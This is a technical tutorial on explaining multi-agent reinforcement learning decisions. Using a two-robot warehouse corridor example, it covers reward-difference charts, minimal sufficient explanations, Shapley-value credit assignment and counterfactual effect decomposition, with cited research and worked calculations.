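| Component value | A waits, B enters | A goes, B yields | A goes, B enters |
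|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivery | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| A: battery | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| B: scanning | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| B: delay | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Team return | 12 | 8 | −1 |

Subtracting each alternative from the values for waiting gives two different explanations of the same decision.

| RDX of waiting over going | B reacts | B's action is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A: delivery | −2 | +1 |
| A: battery | −1 | 0 |
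| B: scanning | +6 | +9 |
| B: delay | +1 | +3 |
| Total | +4 | +13 |

The sign of A's delivery bar depends on whether B reacts or its action is held fixed. If B reacts, A gave up deliveries for B's sake by waiting. If B's action is fixed, waiting helped A's deliveries too, because the alternative was a blocked corridor.

The version in which B reacts shows what would have happened if A had gone. A manager who is thinking of changing A's rule for corridors needs this version, because B will respond to the new rule. The fixed version shows whether A was right to stay out, given that B was entering. It suits an investigation of a near-collision, or a situation in which B has already committed and can't stop.

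The assumption can also change which action is best. For an A that maximises its own return, going is worth 7 if B yields and 3 if B enters, while waiting is worth 4. If B yields with probability $p$, A should go when

$$7p + 3(1-p) > 4, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac14$$

Even for a selfish robot, the explanation "A went because it would deliver sooner" therefore leaves out that A also went because B was likely enough to give way.

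*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic et al., 2024) defines both kinds of comparison for recorded episodes. In its example, a clinician and an AI system treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. This is a total effect, calculated with the clinician and the AI responding to the patient's changed condition at every later step. The state-specific effect keeps all their later actions as recorded. Holding B's action fixed at the corridor is a milder assumption, because it applies to one decision and B follows its usual policy afterwards. If B repeated its whole recorded route, it would drive on without reacting to A. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a related measure, which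 isolates the part of an effect that passes through chosen agents.

In the model of Triantafyllou and colleagues, agents act simultaneously, so B can respond to A's move only from the next step onwards. An engineer should check whether this is true of the robots before drawing the version in which B reacts within the same step. That version makes sense if one action lasts long enough for B to see A move, or if a central controller directs both robots. If B chooses at the same time as A, A's going would have led both robots to enter, at least for that step.

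### Getting the comparison from a simulator

If the learned values take the joint action as input, both versions can be computed from the same values. An engineer without such values can run simulations instead. Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2025) do this for simulated traffic with AXIS, a system they present in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. A language model receives a person's question and a record of the scene, then sends queries to the simulator. One query forces a chosen vehicle to take a different action at a given time, and another removes a vehicle. The simulator rewinds, makes the change and lets the other vehicles follow their policies. The language model drafts an explanation from the results and may send further queries before it writes the final answer.

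Forcing one vehicle to act differently produces a counterfactual in which the others react. To hold B's action fixed while changing A's, the engineer would have to force both robots' actions. The removal query would also be useful at the corridor. If A enters without waiting when B is removed, its waiting depended on B.

AXIS returns the reward components of only the vehicle whose behaviour it explains. This works for a car whose reward depends only on its own journey. For a robot A that maximises the team return, AXIS would report only A's own components, −2 and −1, and omit the reason A waits.

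CEMA, an earlier system by the same group, has the same restriction. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the system, which explains a vehicle's decision in the following steps.

1. Rewind to just before the decision.
2. Simulate many possible futures (100 in their tests), including the other vehicles.
3. Sort the futures by whether the vehicle took the action in question.
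4. Subtract the average of each reward component in one group from its average in the other.
5. Rank the components by the absolute size of the difference.

CEMA also looks for actions by other vehicles that tend to occur with the decision. In one scenario, a car merges onto a main road without giving way. CEMA explains that stopping would have made the journey longer, and that merging was safe because vehicle 3 had stopped. When asked what would have happened if vehicle 3 had gone straight, it answers that the car would have slowed down and given way. The explanation combines a reason from the car's own rewards with the behaviour of another vehicle that the reason depends on, and an explanation from a selfish robot A should do the same.

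The sorting in the third step can mix up the two assumptions about the partner. A doesn't choose at random, so the two groups of futures may also differ in what the others did. If A mostly goes when B yields and waits when B enters, the averages will resemble the chart in which B reacts, even if B never responded to A. An engineer can avoid this by forcing each of A's actions in the same set of starting situations.

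Learned values have a similar weakness if an agent's partner behaves differently in training and in use. Agents often explore during training by trying random actions, and Juozapaitis and colleagues warn that some learning methods produce values for this exploring behaviour, which can make explanations of the final policy unintuitive. With several agents, the partner's exploration also affects the values. If B fails to yield 10% of the time during training, going is worth $0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 5 = 7.7$ delivery points to A, so A's delivery bar is −1.7 instead of −2. If B yields only a third of the time, the bar disappears, because the 2 points A loses by waiting when B yields and the 1 point it gains when B doesn't average to zero.

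Iturria-Rivera and colleagues calculated their explanations while a fixed rule controlled the network. The trained agents received observations and assigned values to the possible data rates, but their choices had no effect. Every algorithm therefore faced the same situations, so the comparison is fair. However, the values estimate what happens if all three agents follow their learned policies from then on, which none of them did in these runs.

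A caption should therefore state what the partner does under each action. Saulières counts 31 works that explain an action by its expected outcome, of which 16 describe the expected states and 10 the expected rewards. Describing both states and rewards works well here, because a reader who sees "B stops at the entrance" knows which future the bars refer to.

### Too many bars

Grouping the bars shortens a large team's chart, but it can also change the MSX. If an engineer groups the corridor values by agent, the MSX still shows that A lost and B gained. Grouping them by type leaves no disadvantage, so the MSX is empty.

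An MSX can be long if reward components aren't grouped. Suppose A's waiting clears a path for 49 other robots, each of which gains 0.1 points, while A loses 3. The smallest sufficient set contains 31 of these gains, because 30 would only equal A's loss. Grouping all 49 gains into one bar of +4.9, labelled "less delay for 49 other robots", is much clearer.

An explanation can also leave out robots that the action doesn't affect. Freed and colleagues developed a test for this, called partial reward decoupling, to speed up training. They define an agent's relevant set as the agents whose expected future rewards depend on its current action. In one example, a factory robot puts wheels on a conveyor belt, another puts car bodies on it, and a third assembles the cars. The wheel robot can ignore the body robot's reward but not the assembler's. If the wheel robot malfunctions and blocks its neighbour,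 the neighbour becomes relevant too. The set therefore changes with the situation, and also depends on every agent's policy.

Freed and colleagues prove that an agent learning to maximise the team return can ignore the rewards of agents outside its relevant set. If A's action doesn't affect robot C, then C's value is the same whatever A does, and subtracting it from the learning signal introduces no bias. The same fact makes the method useful for explanations:

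$$Q_C(s,a_A,\mathbf{a}_{-A}) = Q_C(s,a_A',\mathbf{a}_{-A}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \Delta_C = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-A}$ is the combination of everyone else's actions. C's bar would have zero height, so leaving it out loses nothing.

The rule needs two changes before it can be applied to a chart. First, it compares an agent's total reward, so if C gains 2 points for scanning and loses 2 to delay, C counts as irrelevant even though two of its bars aren't zero. If the chart shows components separately, each one needs its own test. Second, the rule keeps the other agents' current actions fixed. Suppose A goes, B yields, and B's new position blocks C. Given B's action, A has no effect on C, so C is outside A's relevant set. But a chart that includes B's reaction should keep C's bar, because C still loses points.

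Freed and colleagues estimate the relevant set with attention weights, which a neural network learns and uses to set how much each agent's information affects a prediction. They ignore an agent if its weight is below a cut-off, which rises to 0.01 over the first 15,000 training episodes. For a later version, described in *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), Kapoor, Freed and colleagues also tried multiplying each agent's reward by its weight instead of applying a cut-off, and this generally worked best. They checked the weights on three teams of eight agents, in which agents lost points for a collision only if both were on the same team. Averaged over 5,000 episodes, the weights were near zero between agents on different teams and much larger between teammates.

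This shows that attention can find groups that are sharply separated. But it's a poor basis for deleting bars, because an attention weight measures how much the network uses an input, and a small weight can go with a large change in reward. With learned values for every agent and component, an engineer can calculate each difference directly. The chart should combine the small differences into a single bar labelled "all others". If a chart keeps 4 of 250 bars and each of the other 246 is below 0.05, those 246 could still add up to nearly 12.3 points, about three times the margin at the corridor.

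Multiplying rewards by attention weights also changes the objective an agent learns to maximise. If A's training multiplied B's reward by 0.4, A may not have learned to maximise the team return, and a chart that counts B's gains in full could overstate how much they influenced A's choice. Removing irrelevant agents also won't shorten the chart much if nearly every agent affects every other. Kapoor and colleagues call this the method's main limitation and give a busy traffic junction as an example.

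### Bars in different units

Six points of scanning outweigh two points of delivery only because the designer's rewards put both on the same scale. If B earns 2 points for each shelf it scans, the +6 bar represents about three more shelves, after discounting. Printing "about 3 shelves" beside the bar lets a manager judge whether the extra scans are worth a late parcel. The manager may disagree with the relative weights of scanning and delivery, which the designer might have set without much thought.

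The bar heights should still follow A's objective, including its weights. MacGlashan and colleagues learn each component's value without its weight, so a bar must show $w_c\,\Delta_c$, where $w_c$ is the weight in effect when the agent chose its action. The timing matters if the weights change during training. In one experiment, they raised the weight on a walking robot's penalty for falling from 0.01 to 1, because the full penalty had discouraged the robot from trying to walk. Early in that training, an unweighted bar for falling would be up to 100 times too tall.

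Weights that only adjust training, such as those in the adaptive method of Iturria-Rivera and colleagues, don't belong in the chart, because the agents still choose actions by the unweighted sum of their component values.

Dividing each component by its usual range puts them all on a common scale, but the rescaled bars can't explain a choice that A made by adding up the original points. Suppose the ranges are 2 points for A's delivery, A's battery and B's delay, and 12 for B's scanning. The bars become −1 for delivery, −0.5 for battery, +0.5 for scanning and +0.5 for delay. They add up to −0.5, which wrongly suggests that A should have gone. Rescaled bars can still show that a loss is unusually large for the robot concerned.

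### Large values that don't affect the choice

Some charts, like the "reward bars" in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), show component values instead of differences. Even for a single agent, a component with a tall bar can have little effect on the choice, and a large team adds many more such bars. For example, robot C, scanning shelves at the other end of the building, could have the tallest bar in both of A's charts.

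An RDX needs a specific alternative, which is awkward when A can choose any speed between zero and its maximum. MacGlashan and colleagues developed the reward influence measure for choices like this. Ideally, it would show how far the best policy moves when a component is removed, but that would require retraining the agent for every component. Their practical version compares how the total value, with and without component $c$, changes around the action $\bar a$ that the agent chose:

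$$I_c(s) = \big\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,\bar a) - \nabla_a Q_{\neg c}(s,\bar a) \big\rVert$$

The symbol $\nabla_a$ gives the direction and steepness of the change as the action varies, and $Q_{\neg c}$ is the total without component $c$. Because the total is a weighted sum, the other components cancel, and the influence is $\lVert w_c \nabla_a Q_c(s,\bar a)\rVert$. A component with a small value that changes steeply can therefore have much more influence than one with a high but flat value. Dividing each influence by the sum of all of them gives a fractional influence between 0 and 1.

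MacGlashan and colleagues plotted this measure over time for a simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Progress had more influence than the penalty for falling except when the robot nearly fell into a pit and again when it got stuck. A similar plot for robot A could include B's reward components and show when they started to affect A's speed. Those would be good moments to explain in detail.

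The practical version can't always rank the components. If $\bar a$ is exactly the best speed and lies between the limits, the components' slopes sum to zero. If only two components have nonzero slopes, those slopes must be equal in size, so each component gets 50% of the influence, however much their values differ at other speeds.

MacGlashan and colleagues suggest comparing action probabilities when an agent chooses between separate actions, but they don't develop the idea. One way to do this at the corridor is to suppose that A waits with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin in favour of waiting, and then remove one component at a time from the version in which B reacts.

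| Component removed | Margin for waiting | Probability of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | +4 | 98.2% |
| A: delivery | +6 | 99.8% |
| A: battery | +5 | 99.3% |
| B: scanning | −2 | 11.9% |
| B: delay | +3 | 95.3% |

Only removing B's scanning component changes the decision, which agrees with the MSX. In general, removing a component reverses the choice if that component's advantage is larger than the total margin.

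This test can miss reasons that several agents share. Suppose another robot, D, also gains 6 points of scanning when A waits, which raises the margin to 10. Removing only B's or only D's scanning leaves a margin of 4, so neither seems to matter, although removing both would make A go. The MSX would include only one of them, because either robot's gain is enough to outweigh A's loss of 3. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties alphabetically, so the MSX would always include B and omit D. Combining B's and D's scanning into one bar avoids both problems.

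### What the agent could know

The explanations so far assume that A's choice can depend on everything in the state. When A acts alone, it may not know B's rewards or even whether B is nearby, but B's gains could still have shaped A's policy during central training. In that case, "A waited because B would gain 6 points" describes why training favoured waiting, and A may not have calculated B's gain at the corridor.

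The difference matters when A can't see B. Suppose that when A's sensors give a particular reading, B is at the corridor 60% of the time. Waiting is 4 points better for the team if B is there. If B isn't there, A loses the same 3 points by waiting and nobody benefits. A has to use the same rule in both situations.

| RDX of waiting over going | B present | B absent | Average over what A can't see |
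|---|---|---|---|
| A: delivery | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| A: battery | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| B: scanning | +6 | 0 | +3.6 |
| B: delay | +1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Total | +4 | −3 | +1.2 |

Waiting is the better rule, so A also waits when the corridor is empty. In that case, a chart based on the full state would show a total of −3, as if A had chosen badly for no reason. The averaged chart explains why A waited, while the full-state chart shows how waiting compared with the alternative in the actual situation. To estimate the average, an engineer can collect simulated situations in which A receives the same observations, make A take each possible action in every situation, and average the differences. If A remembers earlier observations, those have to match too.

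A robot that has to explain its actions while working alone would need to store the averaged values or connect to a computer that has them. A copy of B's reward code wouldn't be enough, because the bars also depend on B's policy.

### Choosing the chart

Different questions about the same moment need different charts.

| Question | Rewards to include | B's behaviour | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
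| Why did A wait? | Those in A's objective, with their weights | As A's training assumed | What A had observed |
| What would have happened if A had gone? | Those of every affected robot | B reacts | Full state |
| Was A right to stay out, given that B was entering? | Those in the objective used to judge A | B's action is fixed | Full state |
| What did A's decision mean for B? | B's own | B reacts | Full state |

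Once the question is clear, an engineer can build the chart as follows.

1. **Write out both joint actions.** "A waits and B enters, compared with A goes and B yields" leaves no doubt about the alternative.
2. **Find A's objective in the reward code.** Include another robot's component as a reason only if A's training gave it some weight. Put other effects in a separate chart of consequences.
3. **Calculate every difference under the same assumptions.** Multiply each one by its weight and check that the bars add up to A's margin.
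4. **Check the sign of the total.** If the chosen action comes out worse, look for a wrong objective, information that A didn't have, a partner that has changed since training, or an inaccurate value. A may also have been exploring.
5. **Repeat the calculation with B's action fixed.** If an important bar changes sign, show both versions.
6. **Shorten the chart last.** Remove bars that are zero, group similar robots, and use an MSX if the list is still long. Keep a bar for everything left out.
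7. **State the assumptions in the caption.** For the team-minded robot A, it could read: "A waited so that B could scan about three more shelves, although this delayed A's own deliveries. If A had gone, B would have yielded."

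## Separating who received a reward from who produced it

An agent's return measures the reward it receives, and working out how much reward it produces takes a different calculation. At the corridor, robot A receives a return of 4 and robot B receives 8, but this doesn't mean that B is worth twice as much to the warehouse. A receives only 4 because it waits for B, and it would receive 7 if B weren't there.

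### Dividing 12 points between two robots

Suppose robot A would earn 7 if it had the warehouse to itself, and robot B would earn 8. Together they earn 12, which is 3 less than the sum, because they get in each other's way. How much each robot adds depends on which one we count first.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 7 | 5 |
| B, then A | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 |

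The averages are the robots' Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, pairs them with credit assignment, the reinforcement-learning term for dividing a team's reward among its agents. For a team $N$ of $n$ agents, let $v(C)$ be the return that a group, or coalition, $C$ earns without the others, with $v(\emptyset)=0$. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

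$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the amount that $i$ adds by joining $C$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before $i$. With two robots, each fraction is ½. With three, the fraction is ⅓ if $C$ is empty or contains both of $i$'s teammates, and ⅙ if $C$ contains only one of them.

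For two robots, the formula simplifies to

$$\phi_A = v(A) + \tfrac12\big[v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B)\big] = 7 + \tfrac12(12-15) = 5.5$$

The formula therefore assigns each robot half of the 3-point loss from sharing the building, even though only A waits. The split doesn't depend on who gave way or who could have avoided the conflict, so it's a poor guide to blame.

The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics defines this value by three conditions. First, the agents' values add up to the team's return, and agents that never affect the return get nothing. Second, renaming the agents doesn't change their values. Third, if the return is the sum of two parts, each agent's value is the sum of its values for those parts. The third condition, linearity, lets an engineer calculate the agents' contributions to each reward component separately.

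### What a removed robot does

To calculate $v(C)$, an engineer has to run the system without some of its agents. Most simulators can't delete an agent halfway through a run, so the engineer has to replace its actions. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) compared three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen teammate.

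The choice of substitute mattered a lot in Harvest, a game in which six agents pick apples but must leave some on each tree so that more will grow. The group earned about 450 points, or 75 per agent. An agent's Shapley value differed by an average of 73.1 points depending on whether its substitute did nothing or copied a teammate. The average difference between substitutes that acted randomly and those that copied a teammate was only 20.5 points. Heuillet and colleagues recommend a substitute that does nothing, because substitutes that keep moving can strip the trees bare and lower everyone's reward.

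A robot that does nothing can still reduce another robot's reward by taking up space. Suppose an engineer switches B off and it stops near the corridor. A has to squeeze past, so it earns 5 instead of 7. A's Shapley value falls to 4.5 and B's rises to 7.5. B gains a point of credit because it doesn't obstruct A in this way when it's working.

The Shapley values also depend on how the remaining robots behave when one is removed. A earns 7 by itself only if it detects that B is absent. If A has learned to wait at the corridor even when B is absent, it earns 4 by itself, and the Shapley values become 4 and 8, the same as the rewards the robots receive. A's waiting no longer lowers B's value, since A would have waited anyway. These values describe what the trained policies do, which may be worse than what the robots could achieve.

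The same question arises for teams of language models. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) masks one agent in a recorded run and leaves the other agents and their interactions unchanged. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) instead reruns the system with fewer agents, so the remaining ones can respond. The rerun also captures indirect contributions, such as the largest model helping by scoring the agents' proposed strategies even when a smaller model did the task.

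### Estimating contributions from one moment

Heuillet and colleagues averaged each agent's contribution over many episodes. In Harvest, they found an agent with a contribution near zero, which wandered and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map. When they removed it, the group's total reward stayed at about 450. But they acknowledge that such averages can't explain a single episode or action.

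*Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to estimate agent $i$'s contribution starting from a chosen state.

1. It picks a random coalition of the other agents, with the probabilities in the Shapley formula.
2. It resets the simulator to the chosen state and runs it to the end of the episode, with only the coalition acting. Everyone else does nothing.
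3. It resets the simulator to the same state and random seed, then runs it again with agent $i$ acting too.
4. It subtracts the first run's total reward from the second's, repeats the process $M$ times and averages the differences.

Repeating the seed keeps luck from being mistaken for a contribution, but only if the random events stay matched. If an extra robot makes the simulator draw one more random number, every later event may change, so an engineer should give each source of randomness its own seed.

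One test used three predators, two obstacles and a prey that moved randomly but repeated its path whenever the program replayed the same starting state. In one episode, predator 1 began slightly closer to the prey and had a slightly higher value. The prey then moved towards the other two predators, and their share of the contribution rose. Predator 0's value fell to nearly zero after the fifth step, although this wasn't obvious from its path. An engineer could have stopped that predator to save energy.

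Just before the catch, the values of predators 1 and 2 also dropped sharply. Both were so close that the prey would soon have been caught even if one had stopped. These values cover only what happens from the chosen state onward, so a predator gets no credit at the end for having helped corner the prey earlier.

The values don't add up to the team's reward here either, because the team loses points for the distance between the prey and the nearest predator even if every predator stands still. Instead, the values add up to the difference between the working team's return and the return of a team that does nothing.

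In the other test, agents adjusted the tilt of three antennas on a mobile-network mast. The shared reward was the percentage of users with good signal and coverage. Antenna 2 served the highest percentage of its own users well, but antenna 0 contributed the most to the shared reward because it covered the largest area. Ruggeri and colleagues removed an antenna by cutting its power to zero, which the agents can't do. The values therefore measure the benefit of having an antenna switched on. An engineer could measure the benefit of its learned tilting by leaving the power on and holding the tilt fixed.

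Ruggeri and colleagues also compared average contributions with simple measures of each agent's work.

| Setting | Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Predators with equal speeds | Share of catches | 0.9972 |
| Predators with unequal speeds | Share of catches | 0.9987 |
| Antennas with 20 users each | Share of users | 0.9995 |
| Antennas with 4, 8 and 16 users | Share of users | 0.9997 |

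The agreement is close, but cosine similarity can be high even when the shares differ considerably. For example, shares of 20%, 30% and 50% have a cosine similarity of 0.94 to three equal shares.

All of this requires a simulator that can return to any state, or a learned model of one. It also takes $2M$ runs per agent for each state. Heuillet and colleagues took about ten hours to estimate values for five Harvest agents with $M = 1{,}000$ on an ordinary six-core processor.

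### Learning contributions during training

SQDDPG, a method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) presented in *Shapley Q-value*, learns contributions while it trains the agents. For each agent, a neural network takes the state and the actions of a coalition, with zeros in place of everyone else's actions, and estimates how much the agent adds. The average over sampled coalitions is the agent's Shapley Q-value, which guides its policy. Training adjusts the networks so that the sum of these values predicts the team's return:

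$$\sum_i Q^{\phi}_i(s,a_i) \approx r_{\text{team}} + \gamma \sum_i Q^{\phi}_i(s',a'_i)$$

In the hardest version of a traffic task, SQDDPG avoided collisions in 87.0% of episodes, compared with 85.3% for the next best method. In a predator task, its values had a correlation of 0.32 with how close each predator was to the prey, while the other methods reached at most 0.13. This fits the idea that closer predators contribute more, but closeness accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the values.

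Ruggeri and colleagues calculated exact contributions in the predator task by running all eight coalitions, then compared them with the estimates from their simulated runs and from SQDDPG. The estimates from simulated runs were consistently more accurate, and improved as the researchers sampled more coalitions. SQDDPG's estimates were only slightly better than random numbers and didn't improve noticeably with more samples. The comparison somewhat favours the simulated runs, because the exact values used the same definition of removal as those runs and, unlike SQDDPG, no discounting.

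Ruggeri and colleagues also blame imperfect training, but a more basic problem is that every agent is present throughout training, so the data never show what a smaller team would earn. As with VDN, training fits only the total.

The theory behind SQDDPG also assumes that groups earn at least as much together as they do apart. The corridor robots break this assumption, since they earn 12 together but 7 + 8 apart. Researchers are still looking for better ways to learn Shapley values. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains values to satisfy Shapley's conditions directly, partly because learning a separate value for many coalitions has made earlier methods unstable.

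### Who contributed to whose reward

Ruggeri and colleagues studied teams with one shared reward. In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) argues that reward decomposition doesn't extend naturally to several agents, because some rewards emerge from the group. This objection is fair when only the group's reward is recorded. If each agent has its own components, the Shapley value's linearity solves much of the problem, because a value for every component can be computed from the same simulated runs.

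At the corridor, A alone would earn 8 for delivery and lose 1 for battery use. With B there, it earns 6 and loses 2. B earns 9 for scanning and loses 1 to delay, with or without A. A robot earns nothing in its own components when it's absent. B's contribution to A's delivery reward is therefore

$$\tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(6-8) = -1$$

The other contributions follow in the same way.

| | A: delivery | A: battery | B: scanning | B: delay | Total produced |
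|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by A | 7 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Produced by B | −1 | −0.5 | 9 | −1 | 6.5 |
| Total received | 6 | −2 | 9 | −1 | 12 |

In the bottom row, A's rewards add up to 4 and B's to 8, which are the returns they receive. The last column gives their Shapley values. B's presence reduces A's rewards by 1.5 points, mostly through late deliveries, while A has no effect on B's rewards. A manager who wants both robots to produce more should therefore look at A's wait before changing how B scans.

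Hausken and Mohr (2001), in *The value of a player in n-person games*, also break Shapley values into a table of what each player is worth to every other player. However, both the rows and columns of their table add up to Shapley values, so it doesn't show who received the reward. The table above needs separately recorded rewards. If an engineer has to estimate them from a team total, any errors carry over into the contributions.

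The table takes little extra work because the simulator can log all the components during the same runs. An engineer who wants to compare the results with component values needs to discount the rewards the same way. Sampling whole joining orders and adding the agents one at a time in each also guarantees that the estimated contributions add up correctly.

### A cheaper measure

Agent Importance, which Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, avoids coalitions. At every step, a program copies the simulator, makes one agent do nothing in the copy and measures how much the team's immediate reward falls. It then averages over $T$ steps:

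$$\text{importance}_i = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t - r_t^{-i}\big)$$

For 50 agents, 50 copies are enough, whereas calculating exact Shapley values requires evaluating about $10^{15}$ coalitions. Mahjoub and colleagues needed about two hours to calculate Shapley values for a single step with 20 agents.

In a food-gathering game and a simulated warehouse, importance correlated at about 0.98 or higher with both Shapley values and the agents' true individual rewards, which the agents never saw. Shapley values ranked the agents somewhat more consistently. The warehouse result is less impressive than it sounds, because the robots earn a reward only when they complete a delivery. If a robot does nothing at that moment, the reward disappears, so its importance almost has to match its individual reward.

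The measure misses any contribution to later rewards. When A clears the way for a delivery ten steps later, the immediate reward may not change. Mahjoub and colleagues tested a battle game in which the best known strategy sacrifices some soldiers early. Those soldiers can't add to the reward after they die, so they get low scores even though the strategy depends on them.

Removing one agent at a time also gives misleading totals, even when a program measures whole returns. Without A, the corridor team loses 4 points, and without B it loses 5, which leaves 3 of the 12 points unassigned. If either of two robots is enough to earn a reward of 1 point, both score 0, although their Shapley values are 0.5 each.

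### Tracing the effect of one action

Triantafyllou and colleagues developed counterfactual effect decomposition, which analyzes the effect of a single action. Shapley values for a whole team don't show this effect. The method changes one action in a recorded episode, then separates the effect that comes from altering the environment from the effect that comes from leading agents to act differently later.

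Write $Y(\text{action}, \text{later actions})$ for the outcome, where "old" means as recorded and "new" means as in the changed episode. The total effect is

$$
\begin{aligned}
Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) ={}& \underbrace{Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{through agents}} \\
&+ \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{through states}}
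\end{aligned}
$$

The proof only adds and subtracts $Y(\text{old},\text{new})$, an artificial replay in which the first action stays the same but every agent later acts as if it had changed.

In the sepsis example, the total effect on the chance of success was 82 percentage points. About 37 points passed through the later actions of the clinician and the AI system, and the other 45 through the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using this split to assign blame. If the clinician could predict how a treatment would affect the patient but not how the AI would respond, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

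The agents' part depends on which artificial replay comes first. Suppose robot B decides one step after robot A, and the team would earn only 2 if both held back. As before, the team earns 12 in the recorded episode, where A waits and B enters. It would earn 8 if A went and B yielded, and −1 if both entered.

| Artificial replay | Through B's response | Through states | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
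| A waits, B yields | 2 − 12 = −10 | 8 − 2 = +6 | −4 |
| A goes, B enters | 8 − (−1) = +9 | −1 − 12 = −13 | −4 |

Triantafyllou and colleagues use the first row, in which B's response loses 10 points because nobody uses the corridor. In the second row, the same response saves 9 points by preventing a blockage. An engineer who wants to know whether B reacted well after A went needs the second row. The two rows can't be mixed, because −10 from the first and −13 from the second don't add up to the total of −4.

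The method uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part among individual agents. An agent outside the coalition repeats its recorded actions instead of doing nothing, so there is no need to invent a substitute. The method divides the states' part among time steps according to how much each step's chance events reduce uncertainty about that effect. In the sepsis example, almost all of the uncertainty came from the patient's condition at step 13.

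### What the experiments found

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on a grid where a language model planner assigned two robots objects to collect and destinations for them. They made one robot pick up a green object instead of the pink one it was assigned. The planner then sent the robot to a different destination, but the method gave the planner a score of zero. The method copies the robot's new route directly into the replay, so the planner's new instruction has no effect there. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean the planner had no influence on the robot.

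The researchers then changed the planner's original instruction instead. The total effect was the same, but all of it passed through the robot's response, because a planner can't move objects itself.

They also generated 600 failed sepsis treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. When they measured the clinician's and the AI's effects separately, the total differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%, while Shapley values added up to it exactly. As expected, the clinician's share fell as the simulated clinician overrode the AI less often, and it reached zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely.

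These results depend on an assumption about luck that ordinary data can't confirm. Suppose two treatments each cure half of all patients. Switching treatments would never have saved a patient who died if both cure the same half, but would always have done so if they cure opposite halves. The recorded success rates are the same in both cases.

Triantafyllou and colleagues choose between such possibilities by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that the possible outcomes can be ranked so that a higher draw of luck never leads to a lower-ranked outcome, whatever the treatment. In the example, this means the same half of the patients would recover under either treatment. They also assume that the sources of luck are independent.

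The grid met these assumptions by design, and its estimates matched the true effects within their standard errors. For sepsis, the researchers had no true effects to compare with. They repeated the analysis with five other random rankings of the outcomes and reached similar conclusions, but every version assumed monotonicity. A warehouse engineer is better off if the simulator records its random draws, because a replay can reuse them. The result then depends on whether the simulator models chance events the way they occur in the real warehouse.

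The computation required grows quickly with the number of agents, though sampling reduces it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies similar ideas to the steps of a single language-model agent's run. It also resamples a decision without changing anything else, to measure how much the result depends on chance at that step.

### When the methods disagree

Each method compares the recorded result with a different alternative, so the same two robots can have several correct scores.

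| Question | Measure | Corridor result |
|---|---|---|
| How much reward did each robot receive? | Own return | A: 4, B: 8 |
| How much does each robot add, averaged over joining orders? | Shapley value | A: 5.5, B: 6.5 |
| How much would the team lose without one robot? | Difference in team return | A: 4, B: 5 |
| What would have happened if A had gone? | Total effect | Team: −4 |
| How much of that effect passes through B's response? | Effect decomposition | −10, offset by +6 through states |

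The measures differ most on A's effect on B. In the table of contributions, A adds nothing to B's rewards, because B does equally well whether A is present and waits or is absent altogether. But B earns 7 points more when A waits than when A goes. A manager should use the zero to decide whether to keep robot A in the building, and the 7 to decide whether A should keep waiting at the corridor.

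## Testing whether the explanations help people

An explanation of robot A's choice may give a reason that wasn't A's, or it may be correct but not help people understand or predict A. Engineers can look for false explanations by running the robots in a simulator, but they need an experiment with people to find out whether a true explanation helps.

### Checking that an explanation is true

Suppose the explanation is "A waited so that B could scan". Its bars are −2 for A's delivery, −1 for A's battery, +6 for B's scanning and +1 for B's delay.

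The bars should add up to the team-minded A's 4-point margin for waiting, and they do. This check can reveal missing bars and forgotten weights, but it can't reveal wrong values if A chooses by adding up those same values.

Each bar should also match the average difference between simulated replays of the two joint actions. In the earlier example, 400 replays of one joint action gave a standard error of 0.2, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.28. A bar passes if it lies within two standard errors, or about 0.57, of the simulated result. A correct bar still fails about 5% of the time, so a correct four-bar chart has roughly a one in six chance of at least one failure. With 250 bars, the engineer should widen the limit to about 3.7 standard errors.

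Researchers have long compared learned values with actual returns in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that a standard algorithm's estimates were consistently too high, and sometimes far too high, on a set of Atari games. Such errors distort a bar when they differ between the two actions.

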